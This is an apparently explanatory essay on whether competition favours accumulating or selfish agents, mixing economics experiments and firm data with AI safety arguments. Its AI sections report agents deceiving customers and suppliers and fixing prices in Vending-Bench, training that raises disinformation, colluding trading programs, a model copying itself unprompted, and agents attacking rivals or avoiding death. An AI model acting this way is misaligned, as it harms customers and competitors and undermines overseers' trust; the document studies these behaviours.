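The catastrophic outcome also depends on electricity having no other use. In that equilibrium the price of electricity is zero, and people give it away. If they could use it to heat their homes, they would not give it away, and firms that made only machines could not pay for it. Ely and Szentes also don't show how the efficient economy would turn into the catastrophic one. They test only whether each would survive the arrival of a few different machines. The model explains why small distortions are hard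 to remove more convincingly than it explains where they lead.

### Whether competition selects for selfish agents

The machines in this model assist people and never compete with them. Ely and Szentes contrast their approach with a 2023 argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks about the advantages that AI systems may have over people in natural selection.

Natural selection does not require genes, and AI agents could meet its three conditions, as firms do. Agents differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new ones from the code and data of old ones, and customers adopt some more widely than others. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies to hand more decisions to AI agents and check them less, because checking takes time and money.

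He argues that the agents that spread furthest will tend to be selfish, by which he means that they promote their own spread at the expense of others. They need not intend to be selfish. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes get better results. A company may also keep an agent because switching it off would disrupt the business, and drop another that is easy to replace. Developers who build considerate agents can lose customers to developers who build less considerate ones.

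One objection is that developers and customers choose which AI agents spread, so the process is more like dog breeding than natural selection. Breeders have mostly produced dogs that suit their owners. Similarly, a shopkeeper has no reason to buy an AI agent that serves itself instead of the shop.

But breeders select only for what they can observe. If one agent earns a shop £100,000 and reports it honestly, while another earns £95,000 and reports £105,000, a shopkeeper who relies on the reports will choose the second. Customers may also accept an agent that harms other people, for example by fixing prices with the agent of the shop next door. Selection by customers therefore protects their own interests where they can check them, and gives other people less protection.

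The three conditions also apply to web browsers and spectacle frames, which have evolved for years without starting to work against their users. The conditions imply that some traits will spread, but which ones depends on what people reward. The definition of selfishness is also so broad that it can cover an agent that takes over somebody's job just by doing it more cheaply, which is very different from deceiving people to gain power.

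Fast copying does not necessarily mean fast selection. A developer can make a million copies of a shopkeeping agent in a day, but it may take months to find out whether the agent runs a shop well. Until then, selection can act only on what quick tests measure. A developer who finds a fault can also replace all the copies at once, which has no parallel among animals.

These objections do not refute a narrower version of the argument, in which competition favours agents that look good to the people who deploy them, including agents that have learned to look better than they are. Such agents will accumulate resources if the people who deploy them want that, as those who deploy trading agents usually do.

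### Useful, pursued, or pursued at any cost

The argument from usefulness predicts that AI agents would accumulate resources even if nobody asked them to. Steve Omohundro made an influential case for this in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. They and others proposed that some goals are useful for almost any purpose, including survival, resources, information and keeping one's final goals from being changed. For example, an agent designed to run eye clinics and an agent designed to make paperclips could both use more money, and neither could continue its work if somebody switched it off.

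Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of the thesis tend to merge:

- Resources would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue resources.
- They would pursue resources so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

In his definition, Bostrom treats the second claim as if it followed from the first. Thorstad replies that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, the trustees of the spectacle foundation could pay for more operations by stealing from the family's firm, but this is no evidence that they will. The step to the third claim is even larger, since most people who want more money do not want to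 rule the world.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the thesis a qualified defence. Tarsney considers an agent with random goals that chooses the option with the best expected result. One option gives the agent more power than another if it allows a wider range of outcomes. For example, one bank account can pay for operations or schools, and a second can also pay for dividends. If the agent is equally likely to care most about any of the three, it needs the second account a third of the time and is otherwise indifferent. If it settles ties at random, it chooses the second account two times out of three.

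The prediction is stronger for a resource that helps with any goal. Suppose more computing power would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal from 50 to 60 per cent, whatever the goal is. Almost any agent in Tarsney's framework would take it. An agent that cared only about success would accept up to a one-in-six risk of complete failure to get it. But Tarsney adds that few real choices are so simple, because most open some possibilities and close others.

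He also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are three possible outcomes and two options. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 60 per cent, leaving the others at 20 per cent each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with either of the others prefers the first option, because it can rule out the outcome it dreads. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, because it has a 60 per cent chance of getting that outcome instead of 50.

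The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. It predicts much less in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent may value. A competitive market is normally such a world, so the usefulness of power alone is least helpful for predicting what AI agents will do while competition is working, and more helpful if one of them comes close to winning outright.

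Tarsney treats goals as random to work out what follows from ignorance about them, and does not claim that developers will produce agents with random goals. Thorstad uses this point to criticise an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed that most ways of assigning rewards to situations favour keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown, which closes every option. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. Because Dreamland offers many options, the same reasoning implies that most agents should enter it. If a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is hardly different from being switched off, then the number of options is a poor guide to what agents will do.

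Thorstad also doubts that training will produce agents with extreme goals, since the standard examples of training gone wrong involve very simple systems. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because an answer in conversation does not show what a model will do when it has money and tools. Researchers have since tested that more directly. Thorstad's distinction between the three claims is more useful, because it makes clear that anyone who moves from "money is useful" to "AI agents will take everything" has to justify the move.

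### Accumulation without a motive

Market competition could favour accumulation even if AI agents had no general tendency to seek resources. Suppose that 990 out of 1,000 AI agents stop working once they reach the target their owner sets, and the other 10 carry on because of an accident of training. Owners like the extra income and deploy 20 per cent more copies of these persistent agents every month, while the number of the others stays the same. After about 25 months, half of all the agents are persistent, though none of them needs to value resources.

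A tendency to accumulate resources spreads among AI agents only if owners like the results and keep paying for copies, and if the tendency survives the next update. Selection can spread the tendency even if agents don't seek resources for their usefulness. It can also fail to spread it when they do, since every AI agent might seek more resources while owners prevented any of them from keeping what they gained.

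### Copying the best strategy

Agents' final goals would not affect the outcome of competition if every agent could accumulate resources as fast as the fastest one. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called a version of this idea the strategy-stealing assumption. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained it in a July 2025 talk by imagining a contest between an agent that wants to make people happy and one that wants to make paperclips. The first can copy everything the second does to gain resources, and they need to differ only in how they finally spend them, so good values bring no built-in disadvantage.

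This assumes the mild reading of the claim about competition beyond markets. Both require that agents can postpone their final purpose without giving it up.

It also suggests how people could keep their influence after AI agents became better than them at every job. Carlsmith separates the worker from the values that direct the work. Parents who hire a security guard to protect their children don't need to be good at fighting themselves. People could likewise compete through AI agents without working, but they would need to own something at the start, and the agents would have to be loyal.

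Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may fail. His hardest case is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and use up resources as fast as possible. In his example, such an agent arrives in a new galaxy and burns all of it to reach the next one slightly sooner. The paperclip maker would not copy this, because it wants to keep some resources to make paperclips, so the locust-like agent gains an edge.

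A more ordinary version might involve two mining companies. A mine yields £100 million if a company works it slowly, or £20 million if the company strips it quickly and moves on to claim the next site first. A company that wants money for cataract operations will strip the mine only if reaching the next site first is worth more than £80 million, while a company that cares only about how many sites it controls will always strip it. The second company ends up with more sites but may well have less money, so whether it wins depends on whether sites or money give it power over its rival.

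Coordination can solve many wasteful contests, but not one with an agent that values growth for its own sake. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals, so each could gain from a treaty. The growth-seeking agent does not see the race as wasteful, so no treaty would make it better off. For this reason, Carlsmith distinguishes failures of strategy-stealing from contests that leave every participant worse off.

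Less extreme values can also put an agent at a disadvantage. It may refuse to lie, or reject a strategy because it would cause suffering. It may have to protect fragile human beings, or spend resources on ensuring that its successors keep its values. A less reflective rival can get ahead while the agent thinks about what is right. These cases support the severe reading of the claim, in which competition removes purposes that are an immediate disadvantage. Carlsmith also sees a gradual pressure toward the locusts' values, because an agent that comes to value growth for its own sake may outgrow one that values it only as a means.

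How much this matters depends partly on whether defenders can hold what they have. One commenter on the talk estimated an 80 per cent or so chance that defence has the advantage in space, and thought that leaving locust-like agents alone would reduce the future's value by about a fifth. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence about wars that nobody has fought. He thinks the best futures would probably require some limits on competition, such as a ban on creating locust-like agents, but fears that the power to enforce those limits could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

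On Earth, ownership already provides a modest defence against agents that want only to grow. Such an agent would avoid paying its owner if it could, but an owner who noticed could withdraw the capital. That defence would weaken if AI agents could own property. Hadfield and Koh discuss making AI agents answerable for the harm they cause by giving them legal personhood, so that people could sue an agent and a court could seize assets held in its name. But an agent with its own assets and no living expenses could reinvest everything. After 100 years it would have about 21 times as much as a family that started with the same sum, earned the same return and spent 3 per cent of its wealth each year.

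The alternative is to register every agent to a person or company that is responsible for its actions. This would keep the gains with the owner, but Hadfield and Koh point out that the law rarely holds people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an owner who tells an agent to "make $1 million" may be unable to foresee or prevent what it does.

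## Experiments with people and with AI agents

Experimenters can control what a decision-maker is trying to achieve, which company records rarely show. They can pay people only for the profit they make and see whether they do something other than maximise profit. They can also run the same market many times and change one condition. The experiment closest to the claim about accumulation puts people in charge of the firm in Dutta and Radner's model, where a firm that maximises payouts is certain to fail eventually.

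### Holding cash to stay in business

In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (Oprea, 2014), each subject managed a firm's cash account on a computer screen. The balance moved up or down by a fixed amount five times a second, and upward moves were slightly more likely. Before each period, the subject chose a ceiling for the account. Whenever the balance rose above the ceiling, the computer paid the excess to the subject. If the cash ran out, the firm was bankrupt and paid nothing more until the next period. Each period ended at a random moment, and any cash still in the account disappeared. The instructions stressed that only cash paid out counted towards the subject's earnings.

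A low ceiling lets money be withdrawn before the firm can lose it, but leaves little to absorb a run of losses. The most profitable ceiling balances these two effects. Oprea chose some settings in which this ceiling usually kept the firm alive and others in which it usually led to bankruptcy. Subjects moved towards the most profitable ceiling when profit and survival went together. When the two conflicted, they persistently kept too much cash.

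The supplement to Oprea (2014) reports some additional sessions. In one setting, the account started each period with 40 points and rose or fell by 1.5 points at a time, with a 52 per cent chance of rising. The best ceiling was just under 11 points, which gave a firm a 33 per cent chance of surviving to the end of the period. In the last five of the 50 periods, the median subject's ceiling was 24.5 points, more than twice the best one.

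These settings imply that the extra cash raised the firm's chance of avoiding bankruptcy from 33 per cent to about 77 per cent and lowered expected withdrawals from about 42 points a period to about 35. A subject who set the ceiling at zero would have received the whole 40 points at once and gone bankrupt immediately. The typical subject kept the firm going much longer but earned less than someone who closed it at the start.

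Confusion alone doesn't explain this. Oprea also compared settings that had almost exactly the same best ceiling but different risks of bankruptcy:

| Best ceiling | Chance of avoiding bankruptcy at that ceiling | What the median subject did |
|---|---|---|
| About 11 points | 88% | Settled near the best ceiling |
| About 11 points | 33–34% | Stayed far above it |
| About 22 points | 88% | Settled near the best ceiling |
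| About 22 points | 33–34% | Stayed far above it |

In the two safe settings, subjects found two quite different answers. In the two dangerous settings, they chose similar ceilings, although the best ceiling in one was twice that in the other. They seem to have aimed for survival and paid little attention to the profit calculation.

Risk aversion does not explain why subjects kept so much cash in the account either. That cash could be lost, so a subject who wanted safe earnings would have withdrawn more of it. In the main sessions, the best ceiling in the dangerous setting was 7 points for someone indifferent to risk, and 6, 4, 2 and zero for increasingly cautious people. The median subject could have earned more on average, with less variation, by lowering the ceiling. Oprea concludes that people mistakenly treat the firm's survival as their own income.

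The mistake persisted when Oprea gave 23 subjects four accounts at once, all with the same ceiling, so that they saw four results each period. At the best ceiling, at least one account would survive about 80 per cent of the time, which should have made any single bankruptcy less upsetting. The median ceiling was still 23 points, close to the 24.5 in the one-account sessions. Avoiding boredom does not seem to be the whole explanation, because subjects also hoarded in the main sessions, where they could change nothing once the period had begun. It might have been a motive in sessions where they could adjust the ceiling during the period, because bankruptcy left them with nothing to do.

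None of the three arguments for accumulation explains this behaviour. The cash had no later use, no rival was building up reserves, and the experimenter didn't remove subjects who ran short. People held on to resources because they disliked seeing the firm fail. If real managers share this dislike, some firms will hoard from the start, so there will be variation between firms for selection to act on.

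These firms differ from the ones that outlast all others in Dutta and Radner's theory, because they paid out everything above a ceiling. Without the random ending, a firm in this setting would last about 18 seconds on average with the best ceiling and about 100 seconds with the median subject's ceiling. Hoarding made the firms last longer but gave them no chance of surviving forever. The subjects had little reason to seek that chance, since they were paid only for withdrawals.

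### Managers who hold other people's cash

Oprea's subjects owned the firms they ran, so their hoarding cost only them. Company managers can hoard at shareholders' expense, or spend the money on themselves. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers are most tempted to do this in firms with plenty of cash and few good projects, and that the threat of a takeover restrains them.

In *Free Cash Flow and Takeover Threats*, Oprea (2008) tested this by pairing one subject as manager with another as investor. The firm received a random amount of cash each period and had nothing useful to invest it in. The manager earned a fixed wage for every period the firm lasted, and decided how much of the cash to leave in the firm, pay to the investor or take personally. Creditors closed the firm if its cash fell below zero. In half of the treatments, the investor could also sell the firm to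 the experimenter at a fixed price at any time, which ended the manager's job.

Managers took more for themselves when the firm generated more cash. The threat of a sale reduced this in cash-rich firms but not in firms with less cash, where threatened managers paid dividends too early. The best policy was to pay nothing until the reserve reached a safe level, but an investor who receives nothing for several periods cannot tell a prudent manager from a dishonest one. Oprea suggests that managers paid early to show that they could be trusted, even though this left the firm more exposed to bad luck.

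Takeover threats can therefore weaken accumulation in two ways, one that helps investors and one that may hurt them. But the experiment probably makes the threat too simple. Its single investor could sell at any time for a known price, whereas real takeovers can be costly and involve many shareholders. The managers also misused money mainly by taking it. Nobody in the experiment had a purpose like that of a founder who keeps earnings in the firm for fifty years, instead of paying them out to investors, to fund cataract operations.

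### Sellers who can see their rivals' profits

Rivalry can lead firms to expand past the point where their profit is highest. Vega Redondo's theory predicts this when firms copy whichever rival earns the most. *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1997) tested the prediction with 120 people, mostly students, in markets of four sellers. Each seller chose an output in each of 40 periods. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make.

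If each seller maximised its own profit given what the others produced, total output would be 79.2 units. A monopolist would produce 49.5. Imitation should bring total output to 99 units, where profit is zero. Between periods, each seller had a random two-in-three chance of being able to change its output, because the theory assumes that firms don't all adjust at once.

The researchers varied what sellers knew about the market and about each other:

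| What sellers knew about the market | Saw each rival's output and profit? | Average total output, last 35 periods | Average total output, last 20 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand and costs | No | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| Demand and costs | Yes | 90.7 | 91.6 |
| General description only | Yes | 105.1 | 96.4 |
| Nothing | No | 102.1 | 93.6 |
| Nothing | Yes | 146.7 | 138.9 |

The first two rows give the clearest comparison. Sellers in both treatments knew demand and costs, and had a calculator that found their most profitable output for any total produced by the others. Seeing individual rivals' profits raised average output from about 84 to 91 units. At those averages, the four sellers' combined profit falls by almost two-fifths, from roughly 1,240 to 750 a period. Each treatment had only six markets, but the difference in output was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in a one-sided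 test.

Output also rose when sellers who knew nothing about the market could see rivals' profits. But these sellers lost money in almost every period, and Huck and colleagues suspected that they had not understood the situation. The researchers therefore added the treatment with a general description, in which sellers learned that conditions were constant and the same for everyone. Average output there came close to the zero-profit level of 99. This isn't strong evidence of imitation, because sellers who knew nothing about the market and saw nobody else produced nearly as much. Some of the excess output probably came from ignorance of the market, so the first two rows are better evidence.

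Most sellers did not simply copy the highest earner, even when they could see rivals' profits. Of the 24 who saw these profits and knew the market, 16 adjusted their output at least partly towards the most profitable reply to their rivals' output. Only six moved significantly towards the highest earner's output, and five of those seem to have considered nothing else. A minority of imitators may still be enough to push up output.

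Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002), in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, studied how sellers choose output in markets of three. Sellers could copy the most profitable firm, which should lead to zero profit. They could also follow an "exemplary" firm, whose output would be best for all three sellers if they all adopted it. This should lead to collusion, where sellers hold back output and share the higher profit. Or they could form beliefs about what rivals would do and respond to those, which should lead to the ordinary competitive equilibrium between these two outcomes. The researchers designed three information treatments, each meant to encourage one of these behaviours, and the results largely matched their predictions. So information about rivals can encourage sellers to restrain output as well as expand it, depending on how they use it.

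Sellers' behaviour can also change with experience. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (2015), Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods of four seconds each. Demand and costs were the same as in the earlier experiment, but sellers knew only in general terms how demand and costs worked. In markets with two sellers, each seller produced about 37 units on average over the first 50 periods, more than the 33 that would maximise its own profit if the other also produced 33. The average fell to about 29 over the last 400 periods. Three of the six markets sustained something close to full collusion, and the other three settled near 33 units per seller.

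In markets with four sellers, average output fell from 29 units each to 22, still above the profit-maximising 19.8, and stopped falling after about 600 periods. Towards the end, each seller earned about 222 a period, compared with the 392 each would have earned if all four had produced 19.8. Oechssler and colleagues had only six markets of each size, but their results agree with earlier work in which two or three sellers learned to collude over a similar length of time.

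This makes the argument from rivalry more conditional, since two large firms that watch each other for years may learn to stop expanding, whereas four may never learn to. The experiments also leave out the step from rivalry to accumulation. Subjects kept the profit they made as sellers and could not use it to grow by buying a bigger factory. Huck and colleagues gave every seller a fixed payment each round to cover possible losses, so sellers who lost money stayed in the market.

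### AI agents told to make money

An experimenter can set an AI agent's objective in one sentence. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, used this approach in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and operates a vending machine for a year. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and answers customers' complaints. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location. They can write to one another and trade, but each is scored separately on the money it holds at the end.

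The agent's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after one year. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,000 when running a machine without competitors. The previous best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had averaged about $5,500.

Some of that money came from conduct that would get a human shopkeeper into trouble. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, and it misled suppliers to get lower prices. In the Arena, it persuaded rivals to fix prices, directed competitors to expensive suppliers while keeping the cheap ones to itself, and charged a high mark-up to a rival that had run out of stock. Andon Labs also saw signs that the model had identified the setting as a simulation, so it might have behaved differently with real customers.

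The contest shows which methods an agent will use when told to make money. It cannot show that agents with different goals would converge on gathering money, because every agent was given that same goal. The agents also had no owner drawing an income during the year, so they did not face the choice between payouts and reinvestment that drove the spectacle example. A more informative version would tell one agent to maximise its balance, a second to raise money for cataract operations, and a third to keep the building supplied with cheap snacks. If all three built up similar balances well before they needed the money, that would be evidence for the claim.

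### Training agents on success

Competition can also change an AI model itself, if developers train the model on whatever wins. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Other language models played the audience and chose between competing texts. El and Zou then trained the writers on the feedback and compared them with the originals. In the headline results, the gains came with more dishonesty:

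| Contest | Gain from training | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The models had instructions to stay truthful. Part of the training worked much like Alchian's selection, because it kept the winning texts and used them to train the next version, so dishonesty could arise without anyone intending it. The result fits the narrower argument that competition favours agents that look good to the people who choose them.

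It is less clear how far this result carries over to real markets. Simulated customers could not return a disappointing product or warn their friends, and real customers punish some of the dishonesty that worked in the experiment. The experiment also relied on language models to judge which texts were deceptive. The writers competed for customers, votes and attention but never received resources to keep or spend, so the experiment is more about honesty than accumulation.

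In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated trading programs that learn by trial and error. Several programs received the same information about an asset's value, and each decided how much to trade. Large orders moved the price and left less profit for everyone. The programs learned to place smaller orders and earned more than competing traders should, without communicating or being told to cooperate.

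The researchers found that this happened in two ways. When prices were a good enough guide to what others were doing, the programs learned to trade gently and to respond aggressively if the price suggested that another trader had stopped doing so, as a human cartel might. When prices were too noisy for that, the programs traded gently by mistake. If large orders would earn more on average but happen to do badly the first few times, a program stops placing them and so never corrects its estimate. A lucky run doesn't have the same lasting effect, because the program keeps placing the orders and its estimate becomes more accurate. Programs that learn in the same way tend to acquire the same bias, and together they profit from it.

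Like the people in some of the two-seller markets, these programs ended up profiting from restraint. Restraint would have been much harder to sustain if they had competed to own the largest share of the market. Every program also had the same objective, and its past profits did not determine how much it could trade.

### Changing the agent's goal

To test whether competition rewards accumulation whatever the objectives, an experiment has to vary the objectives. Such experiments appear to be scarce, and the closest ones examine only part of the question. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, He and colleagues (2025) gave language models a range of tasks and looked for behaviour that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. In one case, a model whose task was to make money tried to copy itself, which nobody had suggested. But a handful of such cases does not establish how often agents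 with unrelated goals would seek the same resources, and the models were not competing with one another.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025) came closer to a test that included selection in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* They placed agents in a simple simulated world. The agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack others, and they died if they ran out of energy. The researchers did not instruct them to survive. When energy was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared. When it was very scarce, some of the strongest models attacked others for energy more than 80 per cent of the time.

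The researchers then gave agents the task of fetching treasure. All of them did so when the route was safe, but the share that complied fell as low as 33 per cent when the route crossed a lethal zone. An agent that dies cannot fetch treasure, so avoiding the zone could be a sensible means to its goal. It could equally be a habit learned from the many human stories and games in which characters try not to die. To tell which, researchers would have to vary the goal further, for example by making the agent's death the surest way to deliver the treasure. An agent that valued survival only as a means should then accept death.

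Reproduction in this simulated world also differs from selection in the economic models. A new agent runs on the same trained language model as its parent, so no number of births would change the model's general tendencies. Competition could favour one goal over another only if agents started with different goals, their earnings paid for more copies of them, and the copies kept their parents' goals. An experiment could meet those conditions with existing methods. It would also need to let owners withdraw money.

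## Company data: which firms grow and which fail

Friedman argued that profitable firms gain the resources to expand and unprofitable ones lose them. Economists have used company accounts to measure how strong this effect is, mainly in two ways.

One way to test this is to compare firms' profit or productivity with their growth, or with whether they go out of business. Productivity here means output per worker, or output relative to all the firm's inputs. Economists usually run a regression, which finds the formula that best predicts growth from profit and shows how much of the variation in growth it accounts for. If profit accounts for 10 per cent of the variation, and profit and growth both follow a bell curve, a firm with above-average profit has roughly a 60 per cent chance of above-average growth, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

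The other way is to split the change in an industry's productivity into improvement within firms and movement of market share between them. Suppose two spectacle makers employ the same number of people. One produces £60,000 of value per worker and the other £40,000, so the average is £50,000. A year later, both produce £1,000 more per worker, and the more productive firm employs 60 per cent of the workers. The average is now £53,000. Improvement within the firms accounts for £1,000 of the increase. The other £2,000 comes from the shift of workers to the more productive firm, and economists treat this part as a sign of selection.

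### Efficiency, prices and survival

Many studies measure a factory's productivity by the value of its sales, because few records include physical quantities. This measure mixes up efficiency and price. A factory that makes 110 pairs of spectacles per worker and sells them at £9 has sales of £990 per worker. One that makes 100 pairs per worker and sells them at £10 has sales of £1,000 per worker, so it looks more productive although it makes fewer pairs per worker.

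*Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) avoided this problem by using separate records of quantities and prices for US factories that made fairly uniform products, such as concrete and bread. The more efficient factories tended to charge less, so their sales figures reflected only part of their advantage. Earlier studies had therefore underestimated how much both efficiency and strong demand help a factory survive. Selection works on profitability, so an inefficient factory can outlast a more efficient one if its customers are loyal and will pay more.

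New factories in these industries were about as efficient as old ones and charged lower prices, but they faced much weaker demand. A customer base seems to be a resource that takes time to build, and it protects the firms that already have one.

Ready-mix concrete starts to harden in the truck, so plants can supply only nearby building sites. The United States therefore has hundreds of separate local markets for the same product, which makes the industry especially useful for studying competition. Collard-Wexler (2007), in *Productivity Dispersion and Plant Selection in the Ready-Mix Concrete Industry*, reported that a plant at the 75th percentile of productivity produced 25 per cent more than one at the 25th. He estimated that the less productive plant's profits were $300,000 lower. Some of this gap could be measurement error. If most of it is real, selection leaves a lot of inefficiency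 in place.

Syverson found in 2004 that areas with more demand for concrete, and so more plants close together, had higher average productivity and fewer very unproductive plants. He attributed this to selection, because customers with more choice abandon the worst plants.

In *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, Backus (2020) tested that explanation with US census data from 1982, 1987 and 1992. About a third of the plants disappeared between one census and the next, so there was plenty of room for selection. Yet he found no sign that customers shifted more strongly towards productive plants in more competitive markets. Using a model of plants' decisions to close, he also attributed the link between competition and productivity to changes inside the plants. If closures explained the link, competition should mainly raise the bottom of the productivity range, but he did not find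 this pattern.

Less productive concrete plants close more often, but Backus argues that tougher competition did not strengthen this tendency enough to explain the higher productivity. Instead, plants seem to have responded to competition by changing how they worked, possibly by specialising or by putting more into management. This is closer to the argument from rivalry than to the one from selection, although the plants became more efficient rather than accumulating capital.

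Evidence on young firms is also mixed. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, followed new independent US firms and found that more productive ones were more likely to survive. Higher relative profits made no significant difference, and the two measures together explained little of the variation in failure. This does not necessarily contradict Foster and colleagues. A new firm may report a loss because it is spending heavily on future growth, so its accounts are a poor guide to whether it is viable.

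### Profit and growth

Friedman's argument also requires profitable firms to expand. In *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"* (2007), Alex Coad followed 9,721 French manufacturers from 1996 to 2002. Higher past profits increased the growth of employment and sales but reduced the growth of value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services).

*Corporate performances and market selection* (Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, 2010) examines Italian manufacturers from 1991 to 2004 and French ones from 1989 to 2004, all with at least 20 employees. Productive firms usually had higher profit margins, but those margins were weak predictors of growth. The researchers conclude that profit explains about 5 per cent of the variation in growth in most industries, though the industry averages in their results are somewhat higher, at about 10 per cent for Italy and 7 per cent for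 France. Averaging each firm's figures over four or five years, to give profits more time to affect growth, did not strengthen the link.

Profit margins can have a sizeable effect on growth even when they predict it weakly. Among Italian makers of machine tools, a margin 10 percentage points above a firm's usual level went with sales growth about 6.5 percentage points faster in the same year, but growth varied much more for other reasons. The method compares each firm with itself in other years, so it leaves out any advantage that a firm has all the time, which could be where selection matters most.

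Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, included these lasting differences. They studied 36,144 manufacturers with at least 20 employees between 2000 and 2007, and used productivity rather than profit to predict growth:

| Country | Firms | Productivity growth due to shifts between firms (median industry) | Variation in sales growth explained by productivity (median industry) |
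|---|---|---|---|
| France | 15,371 | 10% | 19% |
| Germany | 7,296 | −1% | 18% |
| United Kingdom | 10,428 | 6% | 14% |
| United States | 3,049 | 9% | 15% |

The negative figure for Germany means that jobs in the median industry moved slightly towards less productive firms. Selection was no stronger in Britain and the United States, although people often think of their markets as more competitive.

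Changes in productivity accounted for almost all of the explained variation in sales growth. The level of a firm's productivity hardly mattered, even though in a typical British industry a firm one standard deviation above the average was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it. Models in the tradition of Nelson and Winter predict that the first firm will steadily take market share from the second.

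Dosi and colleagues suggest that many firms in the same industry do not really compete with each other. Industry statistics group Fiat with Ferrari, but a small improvement at Fiat is more likely to win customers from makers of similar cars than from Ferrari. If so, selection could be strong within each part of an industry but barely visible in figures for the whole industry. But the figures may also overstate selection. A sudden rise in orders increases output per worker before a firm has hired anyone, so part of the link between productivity and growth probably comes from growth raising productivity.

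Size seems to offer firms some protection from competition. In 18 of 20 British industries and 10 of 11 American ones, shifts in market share accounted for a larger part of productivity growth among firms with fewer than 250 employees than among larger firms. The difference was much less consistent in France and Germany.

Studies of timing also raise doubts about whether profit leads to growth. In *Exploring the "mechanics" of firm growth*, Coad (2007) found that French manufacturers typically hired more people first, then sold more, then made more profit. Employment and sales generally did not grow much after profit rose. *Disentangling the firm growth process*, which covers French firms from 1996 to 2004, also finds that growth runs from hiring to sales to profit.

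These results count against Friedman's version of selection more than against the claim about accumulation. The family's firm and the foundation's firm were equally profitable but grew at different rates because their payouts differed, so a regression would find no connection between their returns and their growth. If firms with similar profits have very different payouts, the link between profitability and growth would therefore be weak. Luck, borrowing or a lack of customers could equally explain a weak link, and the studies do not separate these causes.

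The link may also have weakened over time. Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and their co-authors reported in 2020, using data up to the early 2010s, that US businesses had become less likely to expand when their productivity was high and to shrink when it was low. Productivity differences between businesses had grown since the 1980s, which should have moved more workers between firms, but fewer workers moved. Decker and his co-authors found signs that this had slowed productivity growth across the economy. Hiring workers and closing sites may have become more expensive, or firms with market power may have been using efficiency gains to raise their margins instead of their output. In the second case, productive firms could still be accumulating money without gaining market share.

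### Growth for its own sake

Jensen's 1986 argument about spare cash, which Oprea later tested in the laboratory, gives a reason to doubt that the firms that expand fastest do well. They might be expected to if accumulation helped firms whatever its purpose. Jensen defined free cash flow as the money left after a firm has paid for every project that earns at least its cost of capital. Shareholders would do better to receive this money, but managers gain power, and often higher pay, from running a larger firm. Spare cash also lets them expand without having to persuade investors.

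Jensen's main example was the American oil industry. Oil prices rose steeply in the 1970s and left companies with far more cash than they could invest profitably. They continued to spend heavily on exploration that earned too little, and some bought businesses outside the industry, including a chain of department stores. Jensen recommended that such firms borrow more, because managers can cut a dividend much more easily than an interest payment. In 1999 Jarrad Harford found support for Jensen among US companies more generally. Those with unusually large cash reserves made more acquisitions, which tended to reduce the buyer's value.

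Robin Marris had already described in 1964 how takeovers could limit growth of this kind. Suppose a spectacle maker has £100 million of capital and earns 12 per cent on it. If it reinvests £4 million a year, it grows by 4 per cent and pays out £8 million. Investors who require a return of 10 per cent would value it at £133 million. Its managers then decide to grow by 7 per cent a year, which requires opening shops in worse locations, and the return falls to 9 per cent. The firm now reinvests £7 million and pays out only £2 million, so its value falls to £67 million. A buyer could acquire it for little more than that, close the worst shops and profit as its value recovers.

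Managers can therefore pursue growth beyond the point that suits shareholders, but only until the firm becomes cheap enough to attract a buyer. Bottazzi and colleagues note that theories like Marris's imply a trade-off between growth and profit, but they found no sign of one in Italy or France. The firms they studied may not have grown fast enough for the trade-off to appear. Few small manufacturers are also likely to have managers who can expand the firm at the owners' expense.

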